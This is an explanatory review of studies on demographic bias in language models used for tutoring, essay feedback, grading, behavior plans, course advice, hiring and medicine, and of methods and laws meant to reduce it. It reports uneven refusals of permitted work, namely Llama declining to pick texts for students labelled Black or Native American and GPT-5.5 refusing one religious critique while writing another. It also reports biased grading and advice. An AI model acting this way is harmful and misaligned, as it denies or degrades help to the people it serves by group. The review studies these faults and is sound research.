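Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, tested whether models adjust explanations to a student's demographic label. They told the model it was teaching, for example, a "low-income" student, but not what the student already knew, which is what a good tutor would adjust to. In one task, the model chose among ready-made explanations of a subject at different levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote its own explanation, and readability formulas estimated the US school grade needed to read it. The researchers used 27 labels for race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. They ran every experiment on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, and some on six other models.

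The labels made a significant difference in every category. When the three main models wrote explanations, both the difficulty and the content followed common stereotypes about disability, income and national origin. For example, GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student in terms of swapping apples for oranges, and suggested to a high-income student that they might be involved in international business. When the models chose ready-made texts, they often reversed the stereotype. GPT-4o, for instance, gave physically disabled students harder news articles than it gave able-bodied students. This could also harm students by giving them texts that are too hard.

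Weissburg and colleagues report the most bias for income and disability and the least for sex and race. This ranking is hard to interpret because they divided each difference by the spread of scores within its own category. In a category with only two labels, that calculation always produces the same pair of results, whether the texts differ by a tenth of a grade or five grades.

Similar patterns appeared when the models chose competition maths problems with worked solutions. Choosing a problem to suit a low-income student is an open-ended task, even though each problem has only one right answer.

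Llama also declined to choose any news article or other text for more than 90% of requests about students labelled "black" or "native american", but for fewer than 20% of requests about anyone else. Instruction data is a plausible cause of that difference, as it is of the refusals to criticize some governments. It is only one of several possible causes of the other results, because the researchers tested finished models.

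### Feedback on essays

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B comment, as an English teacher would, on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Some prompts contained an extra sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American." The essays stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the feedback came from the added sentence.

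For each label, the researchers found the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback from a comparison set. They compared feedback for the race labels with feedback to students labelled White, and feedback for English learners and students with a learning disability with feedback given without a label. The table shows how common those words were without a label and how much the label added, as a percentage of all the words counted.

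| Label | Examples of distinguishing words | Share without a label | Increase with the label (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmotivated | let's, great | 5.8% | 4.3 |
| English language learner | vocabulary, verb | 4.9% | 3.8 |
| Learning disability | easier, shorter | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| Low achievement | spelling, unclear | 10.6% | 2.4 |
| Hispanic | cultural, English | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| Black | powerful, systemic | 1.0% | 1.9 |
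| Asian | respect, academic | 2.4% | 1.4 |
| Female | love, empathy | 6.1% | 0.6 |

Some increase was almost certain, because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback in which they counted them. The words themselves are more informative. Feedback to students labelled Black contained more praise and fewer words such as "evidence", "claim" and "unclear", so these students got less help with their arguments. Feedback to students labelled Hispanic resembled feedback to English learners, although the prompt contained no indication that they were learning English. GPT-4o told one student labelled Asian to capitalize "I" in order "to show self-respect".

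Part of the adjustment may be good teaching. A student classified as an English learner may want more help with verbs, though not in place of comments on reasoning. A teacher has no such reason to adjust feedback for race, because a student's race doesn't indicate what is wrong with the essay.

Tan and colleagues compare the pattern with research on human teachers, some of whom overpraise minority students and withhold criticism for fear of appearing racist. The models could have learned this from human writing in pretraining, from responses in their instruction data, or from raters who penalized responses that sounded harsh toward a minority. The researchers did not test these explanations.

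The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers used only first names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, so the main results apply best to software that gives a model the student's records. The study didn't measure whether students who received such feedback wrote worse essays.

### Grading

Differences are easier to measure in grades than in feedback, because feedback can be good in many ways and a grade is a single number. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, compared closed and open-ended work. They wrote correct answers to 20 maths questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay prompts, then rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammatical errors, in slang, and in the style of a non-native speaker. One maths answer became "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version from 1 to 10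 and were explicitly instructed to ignore grammar and style.

The models still lowered the essay grades, by these average amounts:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. Of the 12 results for maths and programming, only Qwen's penalty of 0.40 for non-native phrasing in maths was significant. With that many tests, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

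This is some of the clearest evidence that open-ended tasks leave more room for bias, since the design was the same for all three subjects. But the test was small and used invented answers. A calculation is also easier to put into slang without changing its content than an argument is, so some of the rewritten essays may really have been less precise. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that models associate informal writing with poor quality because they learned mostly from formal text. That would point to pretraining as the source of the bias, but they did not compare base models with tuned ones.

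*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used real essays on a much larger scale. The 12,100 essays came from the TOEFL, an English test, with 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 languages. Human raters had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned on 480 other essays paired with human scores, then scored them.

Within every band, the model gave higher scores to essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to those by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 5, the gap was about 0.2 points in the low band and 0.3 in the other two. These small gaps affected which band the model chose for essays near a boundary. Of the essays that human raters had put in the low band, the model put 66% of those by East Asian writers there but only 48% of those by European writers, and it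 placed nearly all the others in a higher band.

The gap may reflect real differences in essay quality. The bands are wide, and human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of the Japanese speakers'. A typical German speaker's essay in that band may therefore be near the top, and a typical Japanese speaker's near the bottom. A fair scorer would then also give the German speakers higher marks. Gayed acknowledges that the data cannot separate this explanation from bias.

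Gayed also checked whether the fine-tuning data was responsible, and concluded that its mix of languages was not. The data contained almost as many essays by Spanish speakers (52) as by Korean speakers (56), yet the model scored Spanish speakers above average for their band and Korean speakers below. Across all 11 languages, the number of training essays did not significantly predict the gap. With only 11 languages, this test is weak, and it used only the number of essays from each group, not their scores. If the Korean speakers' training essays mostly had low scores, the model could have learned to associate their style with low scores, so the fine-tuning data remains a possible cause.

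A cleaner test keeps the writing identical and changes only the description of the student. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, describes such a test by Warr. ChatGPT-3.5 tended to score the same writing lower when the prompt mentioned a low-income background or an under-performing public school. The model is old, but differences in the quality of the writing cannot explain the result.

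### Behavior plans

Teachers also use AI for suggestions on how to handle disruptive students. *AI Teacher Assistants*, a risk assessment by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, advises against using AI to write behavior plans. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a paired-prompt test from the same project. The researchers submitted the same request, about an aggressive student who struggled with reading, 50 times with names associated with White Americans and 50 times with names associated with Black Americans. They used tools from Google Gemini and MagicSchool, which makes AI software for teachers.

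Gemini's plan for Annie emphasized "consistent non-escalating responses". Lakeesha's called for "immediate" responses to aggression, and Kareem's did not mention positive reinforcement. Chalkbeat calls the plans for Black students more punitive, but these examples don't clearly show that, since an immediate response can be gentle. The article does not give the size of the difference or explain how the researchers judged severity. Google and MagicSchool said they could not replicate the findings, although Google turned off its shortcut for generating such plans while it investigated.

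The result is therefore weaker evidence than the studies of feedback and grading. It also cannot show the cause, because the tools combine commercial models with the companies' own instructions.

### Advice on courses and universities

Advice on what to study may influence a student's whole career. *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations* (2024) reports that an average Asian student was three times as likely as an African American one to get a recommendation to study science, technology, engineering or maths (STEM). Poorer students were 30% less likely than richer students to get one. The paper also reports that an LGBTQ+ student was 50% less likely to get one than a male student with the same middling test results, but that comparison is hard to interpret because many LGBTQ+ students are male.

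In another early test, reported in *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Due, Das and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to list things a child could become, and found that first names alone had an effect. The share of STEM suggestions differed greatly between typical girls' and boys' names.

*Where Should I Study?* (2025) found differences by social class in university recommendations. The universities that Mistral suggested for "low-class" profiles had a reputation score 41% lower than those it suggested for "high-class" profiles. This could keep poorer students from applying for the scholarships that prestigious universities often offer, although some difference might be sensible because these students may need a cheaper university.

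*From Interests to Insights* (2024) reports a contrary result for a system that recommends university courses based on students' stated goals. Its suggestions varied somewhat with sex, race and sexuality, but the top three courses were the same for every group. The system recommended a highly technical maths course more often to women and a more conceptual AI course more often to men, the opposite of the usual stereotype. The researchers concluded that the differences did not come from social bias. The model may have relied less on group labels because it had information about what each student wanted. Weissburg and colleagues make a similar point about their own test, which resembled a first meeting between tutor and student.

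For all of this advice, instruction data is only an assumed cause.

### Tutors and learners' mistakes

A tutor may also have to respond when a student repeats a stereotype. Arronte Alvarez and Fincham (2026), in *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents*, tested whether models could recognize stereotypes in tutoring conversations. They used DeepSeek V3.1 to rewrite conversations between an AI tutor and English learners at a university in Southeast Asia, inserting into each a remark that expressed a stereotype, contradicted one or did neither. This produced 1,727 usable synthetic conversations.

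Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then classified the conversations. They were right 50% to 55% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Their average stated confidence when wrong was 90% to 94%. They changed only 0.1% of their answers when asked to reconsider.

Many of Claude's errors were probably harmless. It recognized only 18% of the remarks that contradicted a stereotype, but a tutor who mistakes such a remark for a neutral one does little damage. Claude also missed 44% of the stereotypes, which is more worrying because it might let them pass without comment. The study tested whether models notice bias in a conversation, not whether they treat some students worse than others, so it adds little to the evidence on biased teaching.

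In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) examined whether mistakes in a user's English make a model rely more on stereotypes. They added four kinds of error to existing bias tests: wrong or missing articles and similar words, wrong prepositions, wrong verb forms and misspellings. The tests were forced-choice, and the errors were artificial but matched mistakes that learners commonly make.

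In one test, WinoBias, the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", the pronoun refers to the housekeeper, contrary to the stereotype that housekeepers are women. The bias score is the model's accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype minus its accuracy on sentences that contradict one. When 20% of the words contained errors, which is at the upper end of what is typical for learners, the score rose by 2.6 to 4.4 percentage points in the five open models tested.

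Errors made the models less accurate, especially on sentences that contradicted the stereotype. With errors in 30% of the words, accuracy fell by an average of about 10 points on those sentences and 5 on sentences that fit the stereotype. The models seem to have relied more on the stereotype when a sentence was harder to understand. The effects on bias by race and religion were weaker and less consistent.

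The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 8,978 examples of a similar pronoun task, after removing items that mentioned gender or the occupations in WinoBias. The two training sets were identical except that the prompts in one contained learner errors. The table shows the models' gender-bias scores on WinoBias and on BBQ, where the model answers questions such as who the secretary was when the text doesn't say. A score of 0 means no overall bias.

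| Version of the model | WinoBias, no errors | WinoBias, 30% errors | BBQ, no errors | BBQ, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.2 | 34.4 | 17.3 | 25.2 |
| Fine-tuned on correct English | 27.4 | 34.0 | 16.0 | 29.8 |
| Fine-tuned on English with errors | 28.6 | 31.6 | 23.0 | 19.0 |

Training on prompts with errors made the model less biased toward users who make many mistakes. On BBQ, however, it made the model more biased toward users who make none, with a score of 23.0 instead of 16.0. The two fine-tuned copies were trained on the same responses and differed only in the wording of the instructions, so that wording caused these differences. The experiment covers one small model and doesn't show that errors in ordinary instruction data, or their absence, cause the bias seen in commercial products.

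### Hiring

A reference letter is open-ended text, so bias can appear in the choice of compliments. ChatGPT's letters, for example, described Kelly as "warm" and Joseph as a "natural leader". A ranking of CVs contains no such descriptions, but it can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. Suppose two equally large groups of applicants are equally qualified, but a model scores one group a fifth of a standard deviation higher on average. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread and the employer interviews the top tenth of all applicants, about 11.7% of the favored group and 8.3% of the other will get an interview.

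Jadhav and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilson that ranked CVs for hundreds of job listings, made millions of comparisons, and found stark disparities by race and gender. A model may also react to how applicants write. Marcuzzi and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and others in which models judged speakers of African American English less employable, even after training to remove open prejudice.

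Bias can also favor a traditionally disadvantaged group. In one test, Marcuzzi and colleagues had five models decide whether a man or a woman should get a benefit or an opportunity. Even without errors in the prompt, all five chose the woman more often. Mistral Small 3.2 had the strongest preference, choosing the woman about 69% of the time, while the weakest preference was close to zero.

Instruction data is a plausible but untested cause of most of these results. The best evidence that it can affect hiring is Li and colleagues' experiment with model-written biographies, which shifted models' choices of candidate, but in different directions for different models.

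### Health care

The medical evidence is mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias. In one, by Zack and colleagues, GPT-4 recommended advanced scans less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups than for patients of European descent. In another, Amin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simplify radiology reports, and the reading level of the simplified reports changed with the patient's stated race. Weissburg and colleagues found a similar pattern with students, but in medicine, a patient who gets an oversimplified report may miss something about their illness.

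By contrast, Ito and colleagues found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial and ethnic groups. Ordering a scan or wording a summary leaves more room for judgment than making a diagnosis, which has a right answer, so these results fit the contrast between closed and open-ended tasks. An exception is Yang and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 Turbo invented patient histories and gave racially skewed diagnoses when it wrote medical reports.

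Because race or sex can be medically relevant, a fair test needs cases in which doctors agree that the patient's group should make no difference. An invented patient history is an error even when race or sex is relevant. The GPT models were finished products with private training data, and medical text used in pretraining could explain the differences just as well as instruction data could.

### Effects of wide use

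In a national survey reported by Chalkbeat, about a third of American teachers said they used AI at least weekly. A teacher who reads one plan or one set of comments is unlikely to notice a bias that appears only when many are compared. Prothero (2025), in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*, quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who thought the individual plans for students with Black-sounding names looked "pretty good" until he compared the two full sets.

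Even a teacher who made that comparison would learn little from one class. In the earlier example, a model recommended nursing to Maria 30% of the time and to Mark 18% of the time. If a teacher saw the same percentages among 15 girls and 15 boys, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −18 to 42 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. In a school district with 5,000 girls and 5,000 boys, the interval would be about 10 to 14 points, and the model would have suggested nursing to 600 more girls than boys. The district or the software company could therefore detect a bias that people reading individual answers could not.

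Human review may catch less than schools expect. Prothero describes automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated suggestions too much, and reports Torney's concern that new teachers lack the experience to spot problems. Leaving out personal details only partly helps. MagicSchool tells teachers not to enter students' names, but Tan and colleagues point to research showing that models can infer a student's background from the writing itself.

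Human teachers are biased too. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which teachers had lower expectations of poorer and minority students even when their performance was equal. But a student usually has many teachers, whose biases differ, while a single model could grade essays and suggest courses throughout a school system. A model's bias can also change when a company updates the model. Jadhav and colleagues cite an audit of student selection in which both the size and the direction of the bias differed between versions.

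Tan and colleagues cite early studies in which feedback from language models increased students' motivation and the effort they put into revising their work. Biased feedback could therefore help every group of students and still widen the gap between them.

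## What reduces the bias?

Developers can change the data, the training, or the way a finished model produces its answers. Each approach has worked in some tests, mostly on a narrow target such as repeated character names or unequal treatment of political opponents. No method has reduced bias across many kinds of open-ended task. If instruction data is the cause, changing it is the most direct remedy. Later fixes often require fewer resources, though, and users can apply some of them without access to the model's parameters.

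### Auditing and rebalancing

The first step is to count what the data contains. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Those stories are a likely cause, and the developer could check by retraining the model without them. Counting takes less compute than training, but it finds only skews that someone thought to look for.

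Correcting a skew takes more work. To balance the 900 roasts and 100 curries in the earlier dinner example, a developer could discard 800 roasts and lose most of the data. Including each curry response nine times would keep everything, but the model might memorize those few responses. Writing 800 new curry responses avoids both problems but takes the most work. The developer also has to decide whether an even split is right.

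Direct evidence shows that instruction data covering more topics leads to more varied stories. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories, limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics. With standard SFT, models trained on fewer topics wrote about a narrower range of topics. The sets were the same size, so the limited content caused the loss of variety. The experiment did not measure stereotypes.

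Another method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of each example with the names, pronouns or group labels swapped. If 60 stories are about female nurses and 40 about male ones, adding the swapped copies gives 100 of each. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Ur Raheem, 2026) cites a study by Dinan and colleagues on reducing gender bias in dialogue, an open-ended task. However, swapping doubles the training text, and some swaps make no sense, as in a story about pregnancy. It also can't add what is missing from the data. If every wedding takes place in a church, swapping the bride's and groom's names won't add any temple weddings.

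### Selecting data with fairness scores

Qin and colleagues propose that future research add fairness measures to the software that selects instruction data, but they did not test this. The measures they list include tests based on embeddings, such as WEAT and SEAT, on probabilities, such as CrowS-Pairs, and on text, such as the co-occurrence bias score.

The text-based scores would be the easiest to use, because software can compute them directly from the data. A co-occurrence score compares how often a word appears near female and male words:

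$$b(w) = \log\frac{P(w \mid \text{female words nearby})}{P(w \mid \text{male words nearby})}$$

If "nurse" makes up 6 in every 10,000 words near female words and 2 in every 10,000 near male words, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. A developer could then choose examples that bring the score closer to zero.

WEAT and CrowS-Pairs are harder to apply because they score models, not individual training examples. A developer would have to train a model on each candidate dataset and compare the scores, which is expensive, and a model with a lower bias score might still write biased stories or advice.

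### More teachers and more kinds of people

Using several teacher models might make the training responses more varied than using one. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 kept more variety after SFT on data from a wider range of sources, but their comparison did not isolate the number of teachers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the request made to a teacher can matter more than the number of teachers.

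The study first compared models with people. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Most sets of responses contrasted traditional with secular values, or security with self-expression. For someone grieving, for example, one response might offer the comfort of faith and another the reassurance that healing takes time.

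In English, 21 models wrote almost entirely secular and self-expressive responses, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. Some of the spread in people's scores is probably chance, because each person's score on each scale was based on only about seven prompts. But the models' responses were also narrow in sets of four, the number raters usually see. On average, only 15% of sets included a traditional response. When the researchers instead told a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%.

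The researchers then tried to train two Llama models toward each of the four values, using prompts from PRISM, the earlier collection of feedback from diverse participants. GPT-4o picked the response that best matched the value. Models trained on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, beat their untuned versions about half the time, no better than chance. Those trained on deliberately varied responses from a single model won about 70% to 90% of the time. One of the training methods was SFT on the chosen responses, so the result applies to instruction data as well as preference data.

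Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% of PRISM's 27,172. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, so collecting judgments on this scale is expensive. The training experiments used GPT-4o's choices, not these people's, and tested whether a model could learn one set of values, not whether it could serve people with different values. They don't show how a model trained on the new judgments would behave.

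### Repairing synthetic data

A developer who needs model-written examples can try to limit the damage during training. Li and colleagues, who showed that a model can pick up biases from such text, tested three remedies. One puts a warning before each synthetic example: "The following text may contain bias." Another replaces group labels and names with a placeholder, and changes "he" and "she" to "they". The third adds a term to the training loss:

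$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}[\phi(x,y)]\right)^2$$

Here φ(x, y) is the model's embedding of a prompt and its response, and each 𝔼 is an average over one kind of text. The term is zero when the two averages match. The table summarizes the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Warning | Masking | Extra loss term |
|---|---|---|---|
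| Naming women's professions | Best overall | Weakest | Best when the text contrasted two groups |
| Recommending salaries | Helped with simpler kinds of text | Weak | Helped in nearly all cases |
| Choosing whom to hire | Small gain when 5% of the data was synthetic | Weak | Clear gain when 5% to 20% was synthetic |
| Detecting prejudice | Limited gain | Small gain | Helped when the text contrasted two groups |
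| Writing stories | Helped with one kind of text | Helped in a few cases | Slight gain |

The remedies were least reliable for stories, the only task in the table in which the model wrote freely. Li and colleagues concluded that fixes during fine-tuning are not enough for such subtle biases, and that developers also need to generate the data more carefully.

Masking can remove information that the model needs, and it leaves behind any stereotype that doesn't depend on a group word. The extra loss term compares only averages, and a set of biographies of female nurses and male engineers could have much the same average embedding as a set of male nurses and female engineers. The warning is the easiest remedy to apply but can backfire. On the small share of text that explicitly contrasted men and women, it sometimes seemed to draw the model's attention to the contrast.

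### Training for political consistency

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce differences in how a model treats opposing political subjects. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticism instead.

Their method uses reinforcement learning with two sets of about 500 prompts. For one set, a judge model rewards direct and substantial help. For the other, the researchers first generate a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. The judge then gives the model's answer one score for how close its framing is to the midpoint between them and another for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two:

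$$r = r_{\text{balance}} \times r_{\text{helpful}}$$

Multiplying the scores gives a useless answer zero reward even if it is perfectly balanced, whereas adding them could give it a decent reward.

After training, Qwen 3 14B's score for balanced framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best commercial model on both measures, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The comparison favors the trained model because the test uses the same list of rhetorical faults as the training. Using a different judge, GPT-5.5, to score the test removes only part of this advantage. The model's improvement from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's paired political requests, which used different prompts, is more convincing.

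The method needs no human labels and only about 1,000 prompts. But the test's 50 topic pairs come from American and other Western politics. The midpoint also depends on answers that a model wrote, so if the left-leaning example is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, the point halfway between them leans right. The high helpfulness score also means the model nearly always wrote what the user requested, including one-sided attacks that some developers would rather it refused to write.

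### Keeping the variety of pretraining

Springer and colleagues also developed a method, annotation-anchored training, that lets a model learn from instruction data without copying its narrow range of content. It has three steps:

1. Before pretraining, a language model tags each passage with details such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to write these tags before the text.
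2. During SFT, each response also has tags, but the loss ignores them. The model learns how to write a response that fits the tags, but not which tags are common in the instruction data.
3. In use, the model writes its own tags first and then a response to match. Software hides the tags from the user.

In symbols, the method aims for

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z)$$

where x is the request, y the response and z the tags. R, the choice of content, comes from pretraining, while Q, the way of responding, comes from the instruction data.

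In the largest model tested, with 2.5 billion parameters, story diversity fell from 8.56 in the base model to 6.88 after ordinary SFT, but only to 8.30 with the new method. The new method therefore avoided about 85% of the loss. The two methods' average scores on nine reasoning and knowledge tests were almost the same, at 62.3% and 62.4%. On school maths, the new method scored 36.4% and ordinary SFT 35.4%.

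The main drawback is that the method has to start in pretraining, so developers can't simply apply it to an existing base model. When the researchers added tags only during SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, compared with 6.64 for ordinary SFT and 7.67 for the full method. All the models tested were also far smaller than commercial ones.

A method that preserves the content of pretraining can also preserve its stereotypes. Suppose the tags included a character's gender and 80% of the nurses in a base model's stories were women. Even if the instruction data had equal numbers of male and female nurses, this method would tend to keep the 80%, because it counteracts corrections in the instruction data as well as unwanted losses of variety.

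### Preference tuning that rewards variety

Ordinary preference tuning compares a better response with a worse one, whether or not either is unusual. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also takes rarity into account when choosing the pairs. The model writes several responses to each prompt. The preferred response has to be good and rare among them, while the rejected one has to be poor and common. In the dinner example, that might mean preferring a well-written suggestion of curry to a clumsy suggestion of a roast.

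One method increased the diversity of stories by 74.6% and of the attributes in invented personas by 45.6%, while judges preferred its responses about as often as those from standard methods. Other methods change the loss. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a version that includes a diversity score for the preferred response, and proposes adding scores for novelty, surprise and quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with special tokens that indicate which mode of answering the model should use.

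Some of the variety that ordinary preference tuning removes may not be worth restoring. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only variety among responses that meet a standard of quality. On that measure, preference-tuned models could be more diverse than other models because they produced many more acceptable responses. Methods for restoring variety also reward responses for being rare rather than for being fair.

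### Asking for several answers

Users can also increase variety without training the model. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues introduced alongside their theory that raters prefer familiar text, the user asks for five responses with a probability for each. The prompt can also require every probability to be below 0.10, which pushes the model toward less common answers.

One way to increase variety is to ask a model for several responses with their probabilities instead of a single response. The proposed explanation is that a model that has lost variety gives the most typical response to any request. It answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but a request for several jokes with probabilities produces a typical set, which can include some of the variety learned in pretraining. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as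 direct requests and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more.

Asking for probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling, which asks for answers with their probabilities, with a plain request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. These results may not hold for stories, but a user could reasonably try the plain request first.

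Software, rather than the model, should probably make the final choice. According to its title, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that a model may be able to describe the right proportions without following them. One model had produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. A program that receives five answers and their probabilities can use those probabilities to draw one at random.

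*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* goes further and keeps track of earlier stories. The model writes a story with placeholders for the characters' names, then suggests several sets of names with probabilities. Software chooses set i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\hat{p}_i\,e^{-\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j \hat{p}_j\,e^{-\lambda s_j}}$$

where p̂ᵢ is the model's stated probability, sᵢ measures how common the names already are, and λ sets the penalty for repetition. Suppose one set has a stated probability of 0.5 and a repetition score of 0.10, and the only other set has 0.2 and 0.01. Without a penalty, the software would choose the first set 71% of the time. With λ at 20, it would choose the second 71% of the time.

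Across 44,782 stories by 20 models, one method cut the average chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Banning the most overused names worked badly, because the models began to repeat others, and the share of names found in official records fell by more than half. The successful method needs extra calls to the model, and it controls only names. It wouldn't stop a model from giving every struggling student a different Hispanic name.

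### Telling the model to be fair

A written instruction is the easiest fix. Asking for neutrality reduced the slant Americans perceived in models' political answers, but such instructions can also make answers less helpful. Phan and colleagues tested Claude models with the even-handedness passage from Anthropic's system prompt. The answers became more balanced, but their helpfulness fell by about as much, so the combined score hardly changed.

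Ur Raheem tested reward-guided decoding, in which a judge model checks each word as another model writes. In the most effective version, the judge explains why a word is biased and the writing model tries again. In another, the writing model checks itself against eight principles. Neither version requires access to the model's parameters.

The open-ended test had only ten prompts, each asking for 20 more words. GPT-4o mini's average fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65, where 1 is completely fair. One prompt described a new lead surgeon entering an operating room and stopped just before identifying whom the nurses immediately looked to. The original model continued with "him" and scored 0.30, while the corrected versions wrote "her" or "them" and scored 1.00. Three of the ten prompts concerned gender, and the two main correction methods got full marks on all three. If the other two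 gender prompts had also started at 0.30, these three prompts would account for the entire gain.

The judge also scored one answer at a time, so a method that made every surgeon a woman could get full marks. GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the answers, and no people checked its scores.

Smaller models wrote much less fluently under these corrections. The most effective version required about 1.1 calls to the writing model and 1.2 to the judge per word. Ur Raheem added a quick check to skip harmless words, but for this version it raised the total from 2.2 calls to 2.7. Gemma 3's check also flagged about 95% of words, so it saved almost no calls.

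### What a correction can cost

Some differences in how a model answers different people are useful, such as giving a student learning English extra help with verbs. If a developer masks every mention of language or nationality, the model can't give that help. Keeping those details allows a better answer but also lets the model rely on stereotypes. A more precise rule is to use a personal detail only when it is relevant to the request, but a word filter can't do this.

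Political neutrality can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose one side says that a policy cost $10 billion, the other says $2 billion, and the official accounts show $2 billion. The midpoint, $6 billion, would be wrong. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus, and suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly. They also cite a study by Fulay and colleagues in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. Removing that lean without checking the facts behind it might make a model less truthful.

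A method can also work much better on a benchmark than elsewhere. Ur Raheem's best method raised GPT-4o mini's fairness score from 0.52 to 0.92 when the model had to fill in a single missing word, but the gain was about half as large in open-ended writing. Before relying on a fix, a developer would need to test it on the kinds of requests users make, with enough answers to detect a bias in the opposite direction.

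### Disclosure and the law

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers language models that US federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and tells developers not to build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, guidance from the White House budget office gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

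The order doesn't require vendors to publish instruction data. They can disclose their system prompts, specifications or test results instead. The order's definition of neutrality is also disputed, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template that covers fine-tuning as well as pretraining. This rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Models that were on the market before the rule took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

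The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or grades students, to check their data for biases and take steps to correct them. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education.

A public summary can show that a company used synthetic data or users' conversations, but it doesn't include the examples, so outsiders couldn't do the kind of political audit that Ceron and colleagues did on Olmo 3.
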